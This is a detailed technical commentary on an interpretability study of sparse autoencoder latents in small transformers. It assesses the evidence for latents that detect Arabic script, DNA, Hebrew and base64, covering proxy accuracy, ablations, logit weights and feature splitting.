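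The matching latent in the second transformer is more specific than A/1/3450 for activations between 0 and 1, even though the researchers score both with the same proxy. Errors in the proxy are therefore unlikely to fully explain A/1/3450's low specificity in this range, unless the second latent happens to fire less on the spaces and punctuation that the proxy gets wrong. To test whether the autoencoder has too few latents, one could find the corresponding latent in larger dictionaries and check whether its false activations become rarer. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries but don't report this comparison.

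### The prefix "al-" and the first half of a letter

A/1/3450 also misses some Arabic. In a random set of examples, it doesn't fire on any of the five instances of the prefix ال ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another latent that is specific to Arabic script, A/1/3134, fires on exactly those five. The other known gap is in letters that the tokenizer splits in two. When it splits ث into `\xd8` and `\xab`, A/1/3450 typically fires only on `\xab`, while A/1/3399 fires on `\xd8`. A fourth latent, A/1/1466, also responds to Arabic and related scripts.

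The gap at `\xd8` makes sense because the next token has to complete the letter. After `\xab`, or after a letter that has its own token, the next token can begin a new letter, so one latent can handle both cases. Bricken and colleagues found the same split between latents for Chinese characters in their smallest dictionary.

They also point out that every latent in a one-layer model can be described either by the text that activates it or by the tokens it makes more likely. A/1/3450 does not fire on `\xd8`, which favours the second description. In valid UTF-8, `\xd8` can only begin a character from the Arabic block, so a pure detector of Arabic script ought to fire on it, while a latent that predicts the start of another Arabic letter ought not to.

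This doesn't explain why the latent is inactive on "al-", since another Arabic letter normally follows that too. One possibility is that a separate latent helps the model rule out a space, because Arabic spelling joins the article to the next word. The obvious way to check this would be to compare the two latents' logit weights, which Bricken and colleagues don't do. Another possibility is what later researchers call absorption, in which a narrow latent fires in place of a general one on cases that both should cover.

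A latent can be inactive even when its direction is present in the neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments Bricken and colleagues published with their study, trained a similar autoencoder on another one-layer model. He found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the direction that activates each latent and the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. His explanation is that the encoder has to distinguish a latent from similar ones, while the decoder only has to approximate the feature.

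The decoder directions of the Arabic latents cluster tightly. The neurons' response to "al-" may therefore lie partly along the direction of A/1/3450, with the encoder assigning all of it to A/1/3134. If so, the gap comes from how the autoencoder assigns the response to latents, and the model may treat "al-" much like other Arabic text.

### How much Arabic the latent misses

Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and its proxy is 0.74. If the latent were simply on or off, the approximation that Crall derived would give a rough figure for its sensitivity:

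```
sensitivity  ≈  correlation² / specificity  =  0.74² / 0.81  ≈  0.68
```

On this estimate, the latent fires on about two thirds of Arabic tokens. In a million tokens of training text, the counts would be roughly as follows:

| | Latent active | Latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 880 | 420 | 1,300 |
| Everything else | 210 | 998,490 | 998,700 |

The true sensitivity could be higher or lower because the latent's activation varies. Uneven activation across Arabic tokens reduces the correlation, so the formula may understate the sensitivity. But the false activations are mostly weak and reduce the correlation by less than the formula assumes, which could make the formula overstate the sensitivity. For a rare context, the squared correlation cannot be much higher than the sensitivity, so the latent must fire on at least about 55% of the tokens that the proxy counts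 as Arabic.

Some of the misses occur because the proxy counts `\xd8` as Arabic. Whenever the tokenizer splits a letter that starts with this byte, the proxy adds a miss, even if the latent fires correctly on the second half. Bricken and colleagues describe the gaps in their main latents as rare, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of one token in three, though the true share could be smaller if activation is very uneven. They don't report how much Arabic text the four latents cover together.

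### Effects on the next token

The logit weights of A/1/3450 form two groups. Most tokens have weights near zero. A much smaller group, with far higher weights, consists of Arabic letters and tokens that help form them, especially `\xd8` and `\xd9`.

This result was not guaranteed. The autoencoder is trained on the activations of all 512 neurons, but the next matrix in the transformer reduces them to 128 numbers. The activations can therefore vary along at least 384 independent directions without affecting the output, and the autoencoder's loss does not distinguish those directions from the ones that do affect it.

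The ablations show that A/1/3450 affects the model's predictions on real text. In the short passage where it is active on every token, removing it makes all the Arabic tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. In examples from near the top of the activation range and from about halfway up, the latent also helps the model predict Arabic, and it helps more when it is more active. The only tokens it makes less likely are punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. This happens because raising the logits of Arabic letters takes probability away from everything else, including the full stop at the end of a sentence.

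These examples leave out the weakest activations, where most tokens aren't Arabic, so they can't show whether the latent does anything useful there.

When the researchers pin the latent, the model writes Arabic script instead of continuing to count from 10, but the latent isn't solely responsible for the output. Once the model has produced a few Arabic tokens, other parts of the model that handle Arabic can help continue the text.

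### The nearest neuron

Bricken and colleagues looked for Arabic script in the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, 10,240 examples in all, and found it in only one example, for one neuron. That neuron's other examples were 18 passages in English and one in Cyrillic. A random sample of 10,240 tokens would include about 13 in Arabic script, so Arabic is rarer in the neurons' top examples than in the training text.

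The latent's direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more for 27 neurons. The three largest in magnitude are all negative, which means that the latent lowers those neurons' reconstructed activations. Arabic text therefore differs from other text partly because certain neurons are less active than they would otherwise be. Lists of the passages that most activate a neuron cannot show this.

The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent, A/neurons/489, responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of its activations. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean. Its weights for Arabic tokens average barely above zero, and some are negative.

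Bricken and colleagues think it makes sense for a model in superposition to combine languages this way, because a passage is seldom in two languages at once. Sharing a neuron between Russian and Korean does little harm as long as other neurons help indicate which is present. Someone who studied only neuron 489 would learn that the model distinguishes some foreign languages from English, but would have little reason to suspect that it has separate information about Arabic.

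### Two models, 0.91 and 0.23

The closest match to A/1/3450 in the second transformer's dictionary, B/1/1334, also responds to Arabic script. The two latents' activations have a correlation of 0.91, and ablating either one has similar effects. Their logit weights, however, have a correlation of only 0.23.

A plot of one set of logit weights against the other explains the difference. Arabic tokens are in the top right corner, which means that both latents promote them strongly. Almost all other tokens form a shapeless cloud around the centre. Because the cloud contains so many tokens, it dominates the correlation. For example, suppose that 0.3% of tokens have a weight of 10 in both models, that the rest have a weight of 0, and that each model adds its own random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight. The two latents would agree completely about which tokens to promote, yet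 the correlation would be 0.23. (These figures are invented and only show that such a low value is compatible with agreement on the tokens that matter.)

Bricken and colleagues attribute the cloud to interference. Thousands of tokens share the 128 numbers of the residual stream, so a latent that promotes Arabic letters also slightly shifts the scores of unrelated tokens. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in absolute value. The model can't avoid these side effects, and which tokens they affect depends on the random seed.

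Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then restore them. The useful weights in these networks are known in advance, because each feature should affect only its own output. When they trained two networks from different seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the remaining weights varied independently. The resulting plot looks much like the one for the Arabic latents.

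This shows that interference can produce the pattern, though not that it did so in the 2023 transformers. The three researchers, who also worked on the 2023 study, describe the note as very preliminary. They stopped training early because this reproduced the earlier plots better. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later note from the same research group, measured interference in a trained one-layer transformer. It used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. The researchers removed individual weights and measured the change in the model's loss on its training text. One latent responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest logit weights are for Arabic-script tokens. These weights barely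 affect the output, and the small effect they have makes the predictions worse. Arabic is so unlikely after French that other parts of the model easily cancel the error.

Someone who looked only at the logit weights might have mistaken this French latent for an Arabic one. The activations and ablations both rule out that mistake for A/1/3450. But the result complicates the picture in which large weights are meaningful and the central cloud is noise. In the later model, useful and harmful weights occur at every size. Some of the small differences between A/1/3450 and B/1/1334 may therefore matter, even if most do not. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also reports that removing the least effective 70% of weights of this kind throughout the model increased its loss by only 0.01.

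### Script or language

A/1/3450 also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the Arabic script. Both are Indo-European languages, more closely related to English than to Arabic. They mainly share letters and many borrowed words with Arabic, so it is reasonable to call this a latent for the script.

We can't answer the question from the percentages, because the proxy doesn't distinguish between the three languages and Bricken and colleagues don't report results for each one.

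The logit weights could further test whether the latent represents the whole script or only the Arabic language. In UTF-8, all 28 letters of the Arabic alphabet start with the byte `\xd8` or `\xd9`. Farsi uses some different characters, including its own versions of *k* (ک) and *y* (ی), which start with `\xda` and `\xdb`. A latent for the script should promote all four bytes, while a latent for the language should mostly promote `\xd8` and `\xd9`. The 2023 study singles out those two, but they are also common in Farsi, so the test would need the weights for `\xda` and `\xdb` as well.

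A cleaner way to separate script from language is to write the same text in two scripts. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) does this with Serbian, which has a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet and a fixed rule for converting one into the other. Researchers can therefore change the script without changing the meaning and see which latents change. Hindi and Urdu are the nearest equivalent for Arabic script, but they differ in vocabulary and their letters don't correspond neatly.

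*The Latin Substrate* (2026) finds that in much larger models, the internal representations of Hindi and Arabic become separable by script mainly in the later layers. Script should matter most there, because those layers are closest to the point where the model produces characters. The 2023 transformer has only one layer, which feeds straight into the logits, so a latent organised around script is unsurprising. A deeper model could represent the language separately in an earlier layer.

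The website Neuronpedia lists a latent labelled "various forms of the Arabic script" in layer 31 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and one with a similar label in layer 35 of Gemma 2 9B. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote both labels, and such labels are much weaker evidence than the tests of A/1/3450. Still, the two examples suggest that latents for Arabic script aren't limited to tiny models.

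### Does the direction belong to the model?

Bricken and colleagues argue that if a latent also has important effects on the model's behaviour, it can't just be a property of the data. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Arabic usually follows Arabic in ordinary text, so any competent language model must make Arabic tokens more likely after other Arabic tokens. To do this, the weights after the MLP must respond to the differences between the neurons' activity on Arabic and on other text. Any direction that captures enough of those differences, including the simple difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text, will probably promote Arabic tokens too.

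The ablations show that the model uses this direction, but not that the direction is one of the model's own units. For example, a model might have separate features for Arabic and Farsi, each promoting the letters that are common in its language. Suppose their directions, **a** and **p**, are at right angles and have length 1. An autoencoder with too few latents might learn a single direction halfway between them, (**a** + **p**)/√2, to leave room for something else. This latent's activation would be about 7.1 both on an Arabic passage where the neurons' activity is 10**a** and on a Farsi passage where it is 10**p**.

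The halfway latent would fire specifically on Arabic script and promote the letters of both languages. Ablating it on the Arabic passage would leave 5**a** − 5**p**, which halves the Arabic signal and adds a push against Farsi, so predictions of Arabic letters would get worse. Pinning it would produce text in Arabic script. Another autoencoder, trained on a second model with the same two features, could learn the same halfway latent, and the two latents would match closely. The halfway latent would pass all of these tests, although the model in the example has no single feature for Arabic script.

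## The DNA and Hebrew latents

Bricken and colleagues mostly judge the Arabic-script latent by how well it matches its proxy. For the DNA latent, A/1/2937, they instead argue that the latent recognises DNA better than the proxy does. The Hebrew latent, A/1/416, matches its proxy much less closely than the other two match theirs, and they say little about why.

### Ten out of ten

A/1/2937 responds to long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G, which stand for the four bases of DNA. Nearly all proxy scores for DNA are clearly positive or negative, so Bricken and colleagues reduce them to a yes or no. This binary proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the latent's activation. By the same reasoning as for the Arabic-script latent, the DNA latent must fire on at least about 64% of the tokens that the proxy counts as DNA.

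All ten of the random examples with an activation above 6 are DNA, but ten is a small sample. If the true share were only 74%, all ten would still be DNA about one time in 20. At lower activations, the proxy doesn't count many of the tokens as DNA.

The correlation alone can't show whether the errors come from the latent or the proxy. If both were either on or off, a correlation of 0.8 could come from a perfect latent and a proxy that detects only 64% of the DNA, or from a perfect proxy and a latent that fires on all DNA but has 36% of its activations on other text. The researchers had to read the passages to find out which case was closer to the truth.

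### "TGG AGT" and "5'-TCT"

They printed random examples from four activation levels, including zero, and separated the tokens that the proxy classifies as DNA from those it doesn't. In all but two of the disagreements, they judged that the latent indicated a DNA sequence that the proxy's strict rule had missed.

The simplest case is "TGG AGT", where the proxy rejects the space. Biologists often print genes in groups of three letters because three bases encode one amino acid, so anyone who knows the convention would call the string DNA. The proxy also misses sequences that contain punctuation or have missing bases.

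The string "5'-TCT" is harder to classify. The symbol 5' ("five prime") marks one end of a DNA strand, and biologists usually write a sequence starting from that end. The latent fires on the token `'-`, before the first base. This token isn't DNA, so the activation counts as correct only if the test is whether DNA comes next. The ablation supports using this test, because removing the latent makes the model worse at predicting the bases that follow. Describing a latent by the next token also fits the Arabic-script latent, which is inactive on the first half of a split letter.

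The example doesn't show how selective the latent is at this point. Chemists also write 5' in names such as adenosine 5'-triphosphate, where no sequence follows. If the latent fires there too, it is responding to the prefix, which is reasonable evidence that a sequence will follow. If it doesn't, attention must be bringing in more information about the passage.

Without such a prefix, the latent may not fire on the first few tokens of a sequence. Bricken and colleagues describe a case where only the proxy detects DNA. The text is DNA, and the latent starts firing on the next token. The proxy needs at least two tokens of DNA, so the latent was presumably inactive for the first two.

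A detector that weighs evidence should have a short delay. Suppose that a DNA sequence begins at one token in a million, that CAT makes up one token in 100,000 of all text, and that AGT makes up one in a million (all invented figures). Each has a probability of 1/64 in random DNA. CAT therefore multiplies the odds of DNA by about 1,560, but this raises them to only 1 to 640, so the text is still very unlikely to be DNA. If AGT comes next, it multiplies the odds by about 15,600, to roughly 24 to 1 in favour of DNA. The proxy doesn't account for how rare DNA is, so its score can be above zero long before DNA is the likely explanation.

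### The only DNA latent in A/1

A/1/2937 is the only DNA latent in the dictionary, whereas Arabic and Hebrew each have at least two. One likely reason is that A, T, C and G are one byte each, so the tokenizer never splits them and the model doesn't need a separate step to complete a letter. The latent's highest logit weights are all on combinations of bases, such as AGT and GCC.

By the end of a long DNA sequence, the DNA latent is the only one active. The autoencoder then reconstructs the 512 neuron activations as a fixed vector plus some multiple of one direction. Its reconstructions for AGT and GCC can differ only in that multiple, and any other difference between the neurons' responses to them becomes reconstruction error. This reconstruction may describe the model accurately, since one group of bases is a poor predictor of the next. The lack of detail could also reflect the limited size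 of the dictionary, which has 4,096 latents.

The search for a matching neuron found two candidates. A/neurons/67 is the neuron most correlated with the latent, but DNA makes up only a tiny part of the text that activates it. A/neurons/227 has the largest coefficient in the latent's direction, but its top examples include no DNA. In the second transformer, the latent B/1/3680 has a correlation of 0.92 with A/1/2937, and the tokens that both promote most strongly are DNA tokens.

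Neuronpedia lists two automatic labels for a latent in the larger model GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 described it as responding to nucleotide sequences, while GPT-4o-mini described it as responding to references to genetics and biochemistry, which can appear in text that contains no sequences. For A/1/2937, the proxy mostly rules out the broader reading. A latent for the subject of genetics would fire on so much ordinary prose that it would be unlikely to have a correlation of 0.8 with a test for strings made from the four nucleotide letters.

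### The trouble with checking only the disagreements

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new diagnostic test may be better than the reference test they compare it with. They can retest only the samples on which the two tests disagree, reclassify those samples, and recalculate the new test's accuracy. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998) describes this method and reports the criticism that selective retesting introduces bias. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a review of such methods, reports that experts typically advise against selective retesting for this reason.

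An example with invented numbers illustrates the bias. Suppose some text contains 1,000 DNA tokens, and the proxy flags 700 of them and nothing else. The latent fires on 600 of those 700, on 150 of the 300 that the proxy missed, and on 50 tokens that aren't DNA.

| | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Latent compared with the proxy | 600/800 = 75% | 600/700 = 86% |
| After a perfect check of every disagreement | 750/800 = 94% | 750/850 = 88% |
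| Truth | 750/800 = 94% | 750/1,000 = 75% |

Checking only the tokens where the latent and the proxy disagree corrects the specificity but leaves the sensitivity too high, because it skips the 150 DNA tokens that both missed. Bricken and colleagues also included random tokens on which both were inactive, but DNA is so rare that a small random sample of these would almost never contain any, even if the latent missed half of all DNA tokens.

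The latent may miss lower-case DNA, the form in which GenBank, the main public archive of sequences in the United States, prints its entries. Bricken and colleagues describe the latent as responding to uppercase strings. The proxy also accepts only capitals, so if the latent does miss lower-case sequences, inspecting disagreements between the two would never reveal it. Bricken and colleagues' conclusion that the latent is "quite sensitive and specific" is therefore better supported for specificity than for sensitivity.

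Judging by eye also makes the proxy less useful as an independent check. The researchers fixed the proxy's rule without reference to the latent, so the latent could fail the test. It is much harder for the latent to fail if they can attribute each disagreement to the proxy after seeing it. This risk is small for "TGG AGT", which few people would dispute is DNA. It is larger for "5'-TCT", because the researchers had to change what counts as success after seeing where the latent fired. The ablation makes the new standard reasonable, but they didn't apply it to a fresh sample.

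To their credit, the researchers reported two disagreements that they could not explain this way, and they left the correlation at 0.8 instead of recalculating it with corrected labels. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, similarly investigates disagreements with the reference method but keeps them in its accuracy figures. The two unexplained disagreements can't be turned into an error rate for the latent, because the researchers sampled by activation level and not in proportion to how often each level occurs.

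### A blind relabelling and a wider proxy

In a blind relabelling, a labeller would read tokens in context without seeing the latent's activation or the proxy's score, as Cammarata did when he sorted images of curves. For each token, the labeller would judge separately whether it is part of a DNA sequence and whether one comes next. Measuring sensitivity would require many tokens on which both the latent and the proxy are inactive, preferably from biology papers, where missed sequences are common enough to find. A second labeller could show how often people disagree about borderline cases such as `'-`.

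A wider proxy would be less accurate on any one passage but could cover all 40 million tokens. For example, it could model DNA as a random string in which each base has a probability of 0.2, a space has a probability of 0.15, and punctuation and symbols for unknown bases share the remaining 0.05. If TGG and AGT (with its space) each make up one token in a million, the score for "TGG AGT" changes as follows:

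```
strict proxy:   ln( 4⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻¹² )   ≈   −3.7
wider proxy:    ln( 0.2⁶ × 0.15 / 10⁻¹² )   ≈   16.1
```

The wider proxy would produce more false positives. A headline in capitals that includes "A CAT" would now score well, so the proxy would need to use longer strings. The researchers would also have to settle its rules before comparing it with the latent, or at least develop them on one half of the data and test them on the other. Otherwise they could keep widening the proxy until it agreed with the latent, and the agreement would mean little.

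### Hebrew and the byte `\xd7`

Every letter of the Hebrew alphabet begins with the byte `\xd7`, which identifies the script but not the letter. Two latents seem to split the prediction of Hebrew text. A/1/416 promotes Hebrew characters and the incomplete characters used to write them, while A/1/1016 fires on `\xd7` and promotes the bytes that can complete the letter.

A/1/416 has a correlation of 0.55 with the Hebrew proxy, which only guarantees that it fires on about 30% of the tokens the proxy counts as Hebrew. Bricken and colleagues suggest that A/1/1016 may explain some of the missing sensitivity, but it probably can't explain all of it. Even if the tokenizer split every Hebrew letter, `\xd7` would make up only half of the resulting tokens. A latent that fired equally strongly on the other half, and on nothing else, would still have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

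Errors in the proxy may account for part of the remaining gap. Some of A/1/416's strong activations fall on tokens that the proxy doesn't count as Hebrew. Bricken and colleagues find that many of these tokens are spaces and punctuation marks, which the proxy miscounts in both Hebrew and Arabic passages.

The proxy may also label some non-Hebrew text as Hebrew. Its rule for incomplete characters can give a second byte shared between scripts, such as `\xa8`, a positive score in every script. A latent that correctly stayed inactive on that token outside Hebrew would then appear to miss Hebrew text.

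A/1/416 also fires weakly on other text, especially in languages with other non-Latin scripts. Shared second halves of characters could cause this too, because `\xa8` is the same token in each script and the model has only one attention block for identifying the script. A dictionary too small to separate related scripts could produce the same pattern, as it could for the Arabic-script latent.

The match in the second transformer, B/1/1901, is some evidence that the low correlation with the proxy doesn't come from random errors in the latent. The two Hebrew latents have a correlation of 0.92, as high as the DNA pair's. If each had a correlation of 0.55 with the proxy and they were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.55², or 0.30, so they must depart from the proxy in much the same way. Errors in the proxy would have this effect, and so would a second latent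 in each dictionary that fires in place of the first on the same part of the text.

### Less evidence for Hebrew than for Arabic

Bricken and colleagues discuss Hebrew much more briefly than Arabic and omit several of the tests from their text. The table covers what they describe in words or numbers.

| | Arabic script | DNA | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training tokens | 0.13% | not given | not given |
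| Share of the latent's active tokens in the context | 81% | not given | not given |
| Correlation with the proxy | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Sorted disagreements with the proxy | a few examples | yes | no |
| Effects of ablation | yes | yes, briefly | no |
| Text generated with the latent pinned | yes | no | no |
| Correlation with the latent in B/1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The paper's online browser displays ablations for every latent, so readers can look up the effects for A/1/416. But the written argument that the Hebrew latent affects predictions relies on its logit weights. The weights for Hebrew characters form a separate group, which is good evidence that the latent pushes the output in the right direction. They don't show how much this matters on real text, where the rest of the model may already favour Hebrew.

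The larger gap is the lack of sorted disagreements for the Hebrew latent, since these need the most explaining. A few dozen examples like those for DNA would show whether its apparent misses are mostly `\xd7`, stray second halves from other scripts, or ordinary Hebrew letters. Only misses on ordinary letters would seriously weaken the claim that A/1/416 and A/1/1016 together cover Hebrew.

### "Invisible in the neuron basis"

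Bricken gives the Hebrew latent as an example of something "effectively invisible in the neuron basis", meaning that someone who described the layer one neuron at a time would miss it. The researchers searched every neuron's top examples for characters from the main Hebrew block and found none. Neuron 489, the mixed-language neuron that also came closest for Arabic, correlates best with the Hebrew latent, A/1/416, but the correlation is only 0.1.

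The empty search is less surprising if Hebrew is rare in the data. If the researchers looked at 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, as they did for Arabic, they searched 10,240 examples. If Hebrew made up 0.03% of tokens, a random sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time, and more often if Hebrew were rarer. Without the true percentage, we can't tell whether Hebrew is underrepresented in the neurons' top examples or just rare in the data.

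Neuron 489 could still respond to Hebrew despite its correlation of 0.1 with the latent. Suppose that the neuron and the latent are either on or off, and that the neuron is on for every token that activates the latent. If it is also on for 99 times as many other tokens, the correlation is √(0.01 × 1), or 0.1. Such a neuron would respond to Hebrew every time, but its activity would be very weak evidence that the text was Hebrew.

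The latent's only input is the neurons, so the information must be present in them. The encoder takes a weighted sum of the 512 activations, which can combine many weak signals into a strong one. Suppose that Hebrew makes up 0.1% of tokens and raises each of 400 neurons by 0.3 standard deviations, and that the neurons are otherwise independent and normally distributed. Only about 0.3% of the tokens that raise a given neuron at least 4 standard deviations above its average for other text would be Hebrew, so its top 20 examples would usually include none. Summing all 400 neurons multiplies the signal by 400 but the noise by only √400 = 20, which puts the average Hebrew token 6 standard deviations above the average for other text. A cutoff at 4 standard deviations would then catch about 98% of the Hebrew tokens, and about 97% of the tokens above the cutoff would be Hebrew.

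Real neurons aren't independent, and their activations don't follow bell curves, but latents do tend to spread over many of them. In *Open source replication and commentary*, Nanda tested this on the other one-layer model on which he repeated the experiment. He had expected many latents to depend on only a few neurons, since few neurons are active on any one input. For each latent's direction, he calculated how much of the sum of squared coefficients came from the largest ones. A single neuron accounted for most of the sum in about 4% of latents, and two to ten neurons did so in another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread more widely.

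Nanda also found that the coefficients are distributed differently from those of arbitrary directions, so individual neurons still have some special status in his model, even though a latent may not be visible in any one of them.

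## The base64 latent and its division into three

The base64 latent, A/1/2357, has a correlation of only 0.38 with its proxy, the lowest of the four latents; the figure for Hebrew is 0.55. It is also one of three latents that respond to base64 in the dictionary with 4,096 latents, whereas the dictionary with 512 has only one. Bricken and colleagues worked out what seems to distinguish the three, and they use the case to support a general view of what happens when a dictionary grows.

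### Three bytes as four characters

Some systems, such as older email software, can handle only plain text. Base64 lets them carry images, encryption keys and other binary data. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out the standard version. The encoder takes three bytes, which hold 24 bits, and divides them into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 and becomes one character. A to Z stand for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the ten digits for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63. A space is byte 32, so three spaces become ICAg:

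```
bytes:        00100000   00100000   00100000
six bits:     001000   000010   000000   100000
numbers:      8        2        0        32
characters:   I        C        A        g
```

Compressed images and encrypted data look almost random, and so does their base64, but base64-encoded text does not. Josefsson warns that a codebreaker could exploit the characteristic distribution of characters that encoding leaves, and a language model could do the same.

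### A proxy that is too broad

Bricken and colleagues describe A/1/2357 as quite specific to base64, based on its activation histogram and random examples from each activation level. They don't give a percentage, although they do for the Arabic latent. They attribute the latent's low correlation with its proxy mostly to the proxy, which also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings. These strings look very unlike ordinary text, but a different latent, A/1/3817, predicts them.

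For example, take four hexadecimal characters that the tokenizer cuts into two tokens, each with an invented frequency of one in 100,000:

```
base64 score:        ln( 64⁻⁴ / 10⁻¹⁰ )   ≈   6.4
hexadecimal score:   ln( 16⁻⁴ / 10⁻¹⁰ )   ≈  11.9
```

The string counts as base64 because 6.4 is above zero, although it fits hexadecimal much better.

Hexadecimal may not be the only problem. If the formula applies as published, any two-character token of letters and digits scores above zero when it makes up less than one token in 4,096. Many abbreviations and short variable names would qualify. The DNA proxy avoids this problem by always scoring at least two tokens together, but the study doesn't mention a similar rule for base64.

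For the proxy's breadth alone to explain a correlation of 0.38, base64 would have to make up only 0.38², or about 14%, of the tokens that the proxy flags. This estimate uses the same approximation as for the other latents. It assumes that the proxy gives a yes or no and catches all base64, and that the latent is on for base64 and off for everything else. Such a low share is possible in a dataset with a lot of code, but Bricken and colleagues don't report how common hexadecimal is.

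The latent also fails to fire on some base64 tokens, mainly single digits, but this can't explain much of the shortfall. Even if digits were a quarter of all base64 tokens, a latent that fired equally strongly on all the others and on nothing else would have a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, with an accurate proxy.

How the correlation was calculated may matter more than either kind of error. For Arabic and DNA, Bricken and colleagues reduced the proxy to a yes or no before computing the correlation, but they don't say whether they did for base64. Raw scores grow with the length of a string. With the invented frequencies above, each two-character token adds about 3.2, so the first token of a base64 string scores about 3.2 and the fiftieth about 160. Scores also vary widely among ordinary words. If the 0.38 correlation was computed from raw scores, even a perfect detector might have a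 low correlation.

A proxy that is too broad also weakens the evidence for specificity, because the histogram's colours come from the same scores. If A/1/2357 fired on some hexadecimal strings, the histogram would show those activations as base64. Readers can partly check for this by looking for hexadecimal in the random examples, but there are few of them.

A narrower proxy would help with both problems. Bricken and colleagues mention in an appendix that they built a similar proxy for hexadecimal and found it helpful, though they didn't use it in the study. They don't report the base64 correlation with hexadecimal strings removed. One could count a string as base64 only if its base64 score is higher than its hexadecimal score. Longer strings would rarely be ambiguous, because eight random base64 characters are all valid in upper-case hexadecimal only once in 65,536 cases. A sharp rise in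 the correlation under this rule would confirm the explanation, while little change would mean the cause lies elsewhere.

The matching latent in the second transformer, B/1/2165, suggests that the disagreements aren't random errors in A/1/2357. The two latents have a correlation of 0.85. As with the Hebrew pair, their agreement with the proxy alone would account for a much lower correlation, about 0.14.

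### The token "fr"

The logit weights for Arabic script form two clearly separate groups. A/1/2357 also has a second group, made up of tokens highly specific to base64, but the transition between its groups is gradual. The right side of the main group tends to contain tokens that are neutral or slightly more common in base64.

Bricken and colleagues explain this with the token fr, which can occur in a base64 string but is also a common abbreviation for French. A token is usually either Arabic or not, whereas any token made of English letters has some chance of appearing in base64. The token fr may already be fairly likely for other reasons, so there is reason for the model to increase its probability only modestly.

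The proxy's formula roughly indicates how large each weight should be. A model that has recognised base64 should raise a token's logit by about the logarithm of how many times more likely the token is in base64 than elsewhere. Suppose that fr makes up one token in 10,000 of all text and zf one in ten million. Each has a probability of 64⁻² in random base64, so the ideal increases are about 0.9 for fr and 7.8 for zf, with other tokens spread between them. A good base64 detector should therefore produce the gradual transition, though this makes it hard to distinguish small useful weights from interference. The logit weights of B/1/2165 show the same overlap.

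The weights are large enough to change the model's output. Bricken reports that activating the latent makes the model write base64. The single base64 latent in the smallest dictionary also raises the probability of tokens such as Qg and zA, which activate it again on the next step. So the model can continue a base64 string without intervention once the string has begun.

The neuron that correlates best with the latent, A/neurons/470, has a correlation of only 0.18. It responds noticeably to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. It makes base64 tokens somewhat more likely, but mostly promotes others, such as filename endings. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the neuron probably helps to represent base64 while mainly doing other things. Someone studying neurons would therefore find base64 more easily than Arabic or Hebrew. A base64 neuron had also appeared in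 Anthropic's 2022 SoLU model, which made the group suspect that many models learn to recognise base64.

### From A/0/45 to three latents

Bricken and colleagues call it "feature splitting" when one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. They train each dictionary separately and compare the results afterwards, so the term does not refer to a latent dividing during training.

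| Latent | Latents in the dictionary | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/45 | 512 | apparently every token of base64 strings |
| A/1/2357 | 4,096 | base64, mostly letters |
| A/1/2364 | 4,096 | base64, mostly digits |
| A/1/1544 | 4,096 | base64 that seems to encode ordinary text |

The dictionary with 16,384 latents, A/2, has many more latents for base64, but the study doesn't count or describe them. Even the smallest dictionary has a separate latent for hexadecimal, A/0/119, so the hexadecimal latent in A/1 didn't split off from the base64 latent as the dictionary grew.

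The three latents in A/1 together seem to cover the activations of A/0/45, but it isn't clear how much they overlap. According to the study, A/1/2357 doesn't fire on all base64 strings. One of the study's authors, posting on social media as thebasepoint (2023), says that it fires on all of them except the single digits. If this is right, encoded text activates both A/1/2357 and A/1/1544, and the split partly divides A/0/45 and partly adds a more specific latent alongside a general one.

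Bricken and colleagues also don't say whether the second transformer's dictionary contains the other two latents. The match with B/1/2165 is evidence that a latent for base64 letters appears in both models, but not that base64 divides the same way in both. They suggest that different splits may be one reason some latents match poorly across models. This could be why the base64 correlation, 0.85, is the lowest of the four, though they don't apply the idea to base64.

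### Why a lone digit rules out another

The tokenizer makes it useful to treat digits separately in random base64, even though each character is independent of the one before it. It uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from small pieces and joins neighbouring ones whenever the combination is in its vocabulary. If 89 is in the vocabulary, the tokenizer will turn Bq89mp into [Bq][89][mp] and never into [Bq][8][9][mp]. After the token 8, a model can therefore rule out 9, or any other single digit, as the next token.

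Ruling out single digits as the next token gives a modest gain. If the digits together would otherwise have a probability of 10/64, their share of the base64 characters, ruling them out multiplies the probability of every other token by 64/54 and lowers the loss by about 0.17 each time.

The logit weights fit this explanation. A/1/2357 and A/1/2364 promote largely the same tokens, but the latent for digits gives digits much lower weights. thebasepoint counts exactly ten exceptions to the agreement between the two sets of weights. Longer numbers may not be exceptions, because the tokenizer can place them after a lone digit. For instance, it might cut 842 into [8][42] if its vocabulary includes 42 but not 842.

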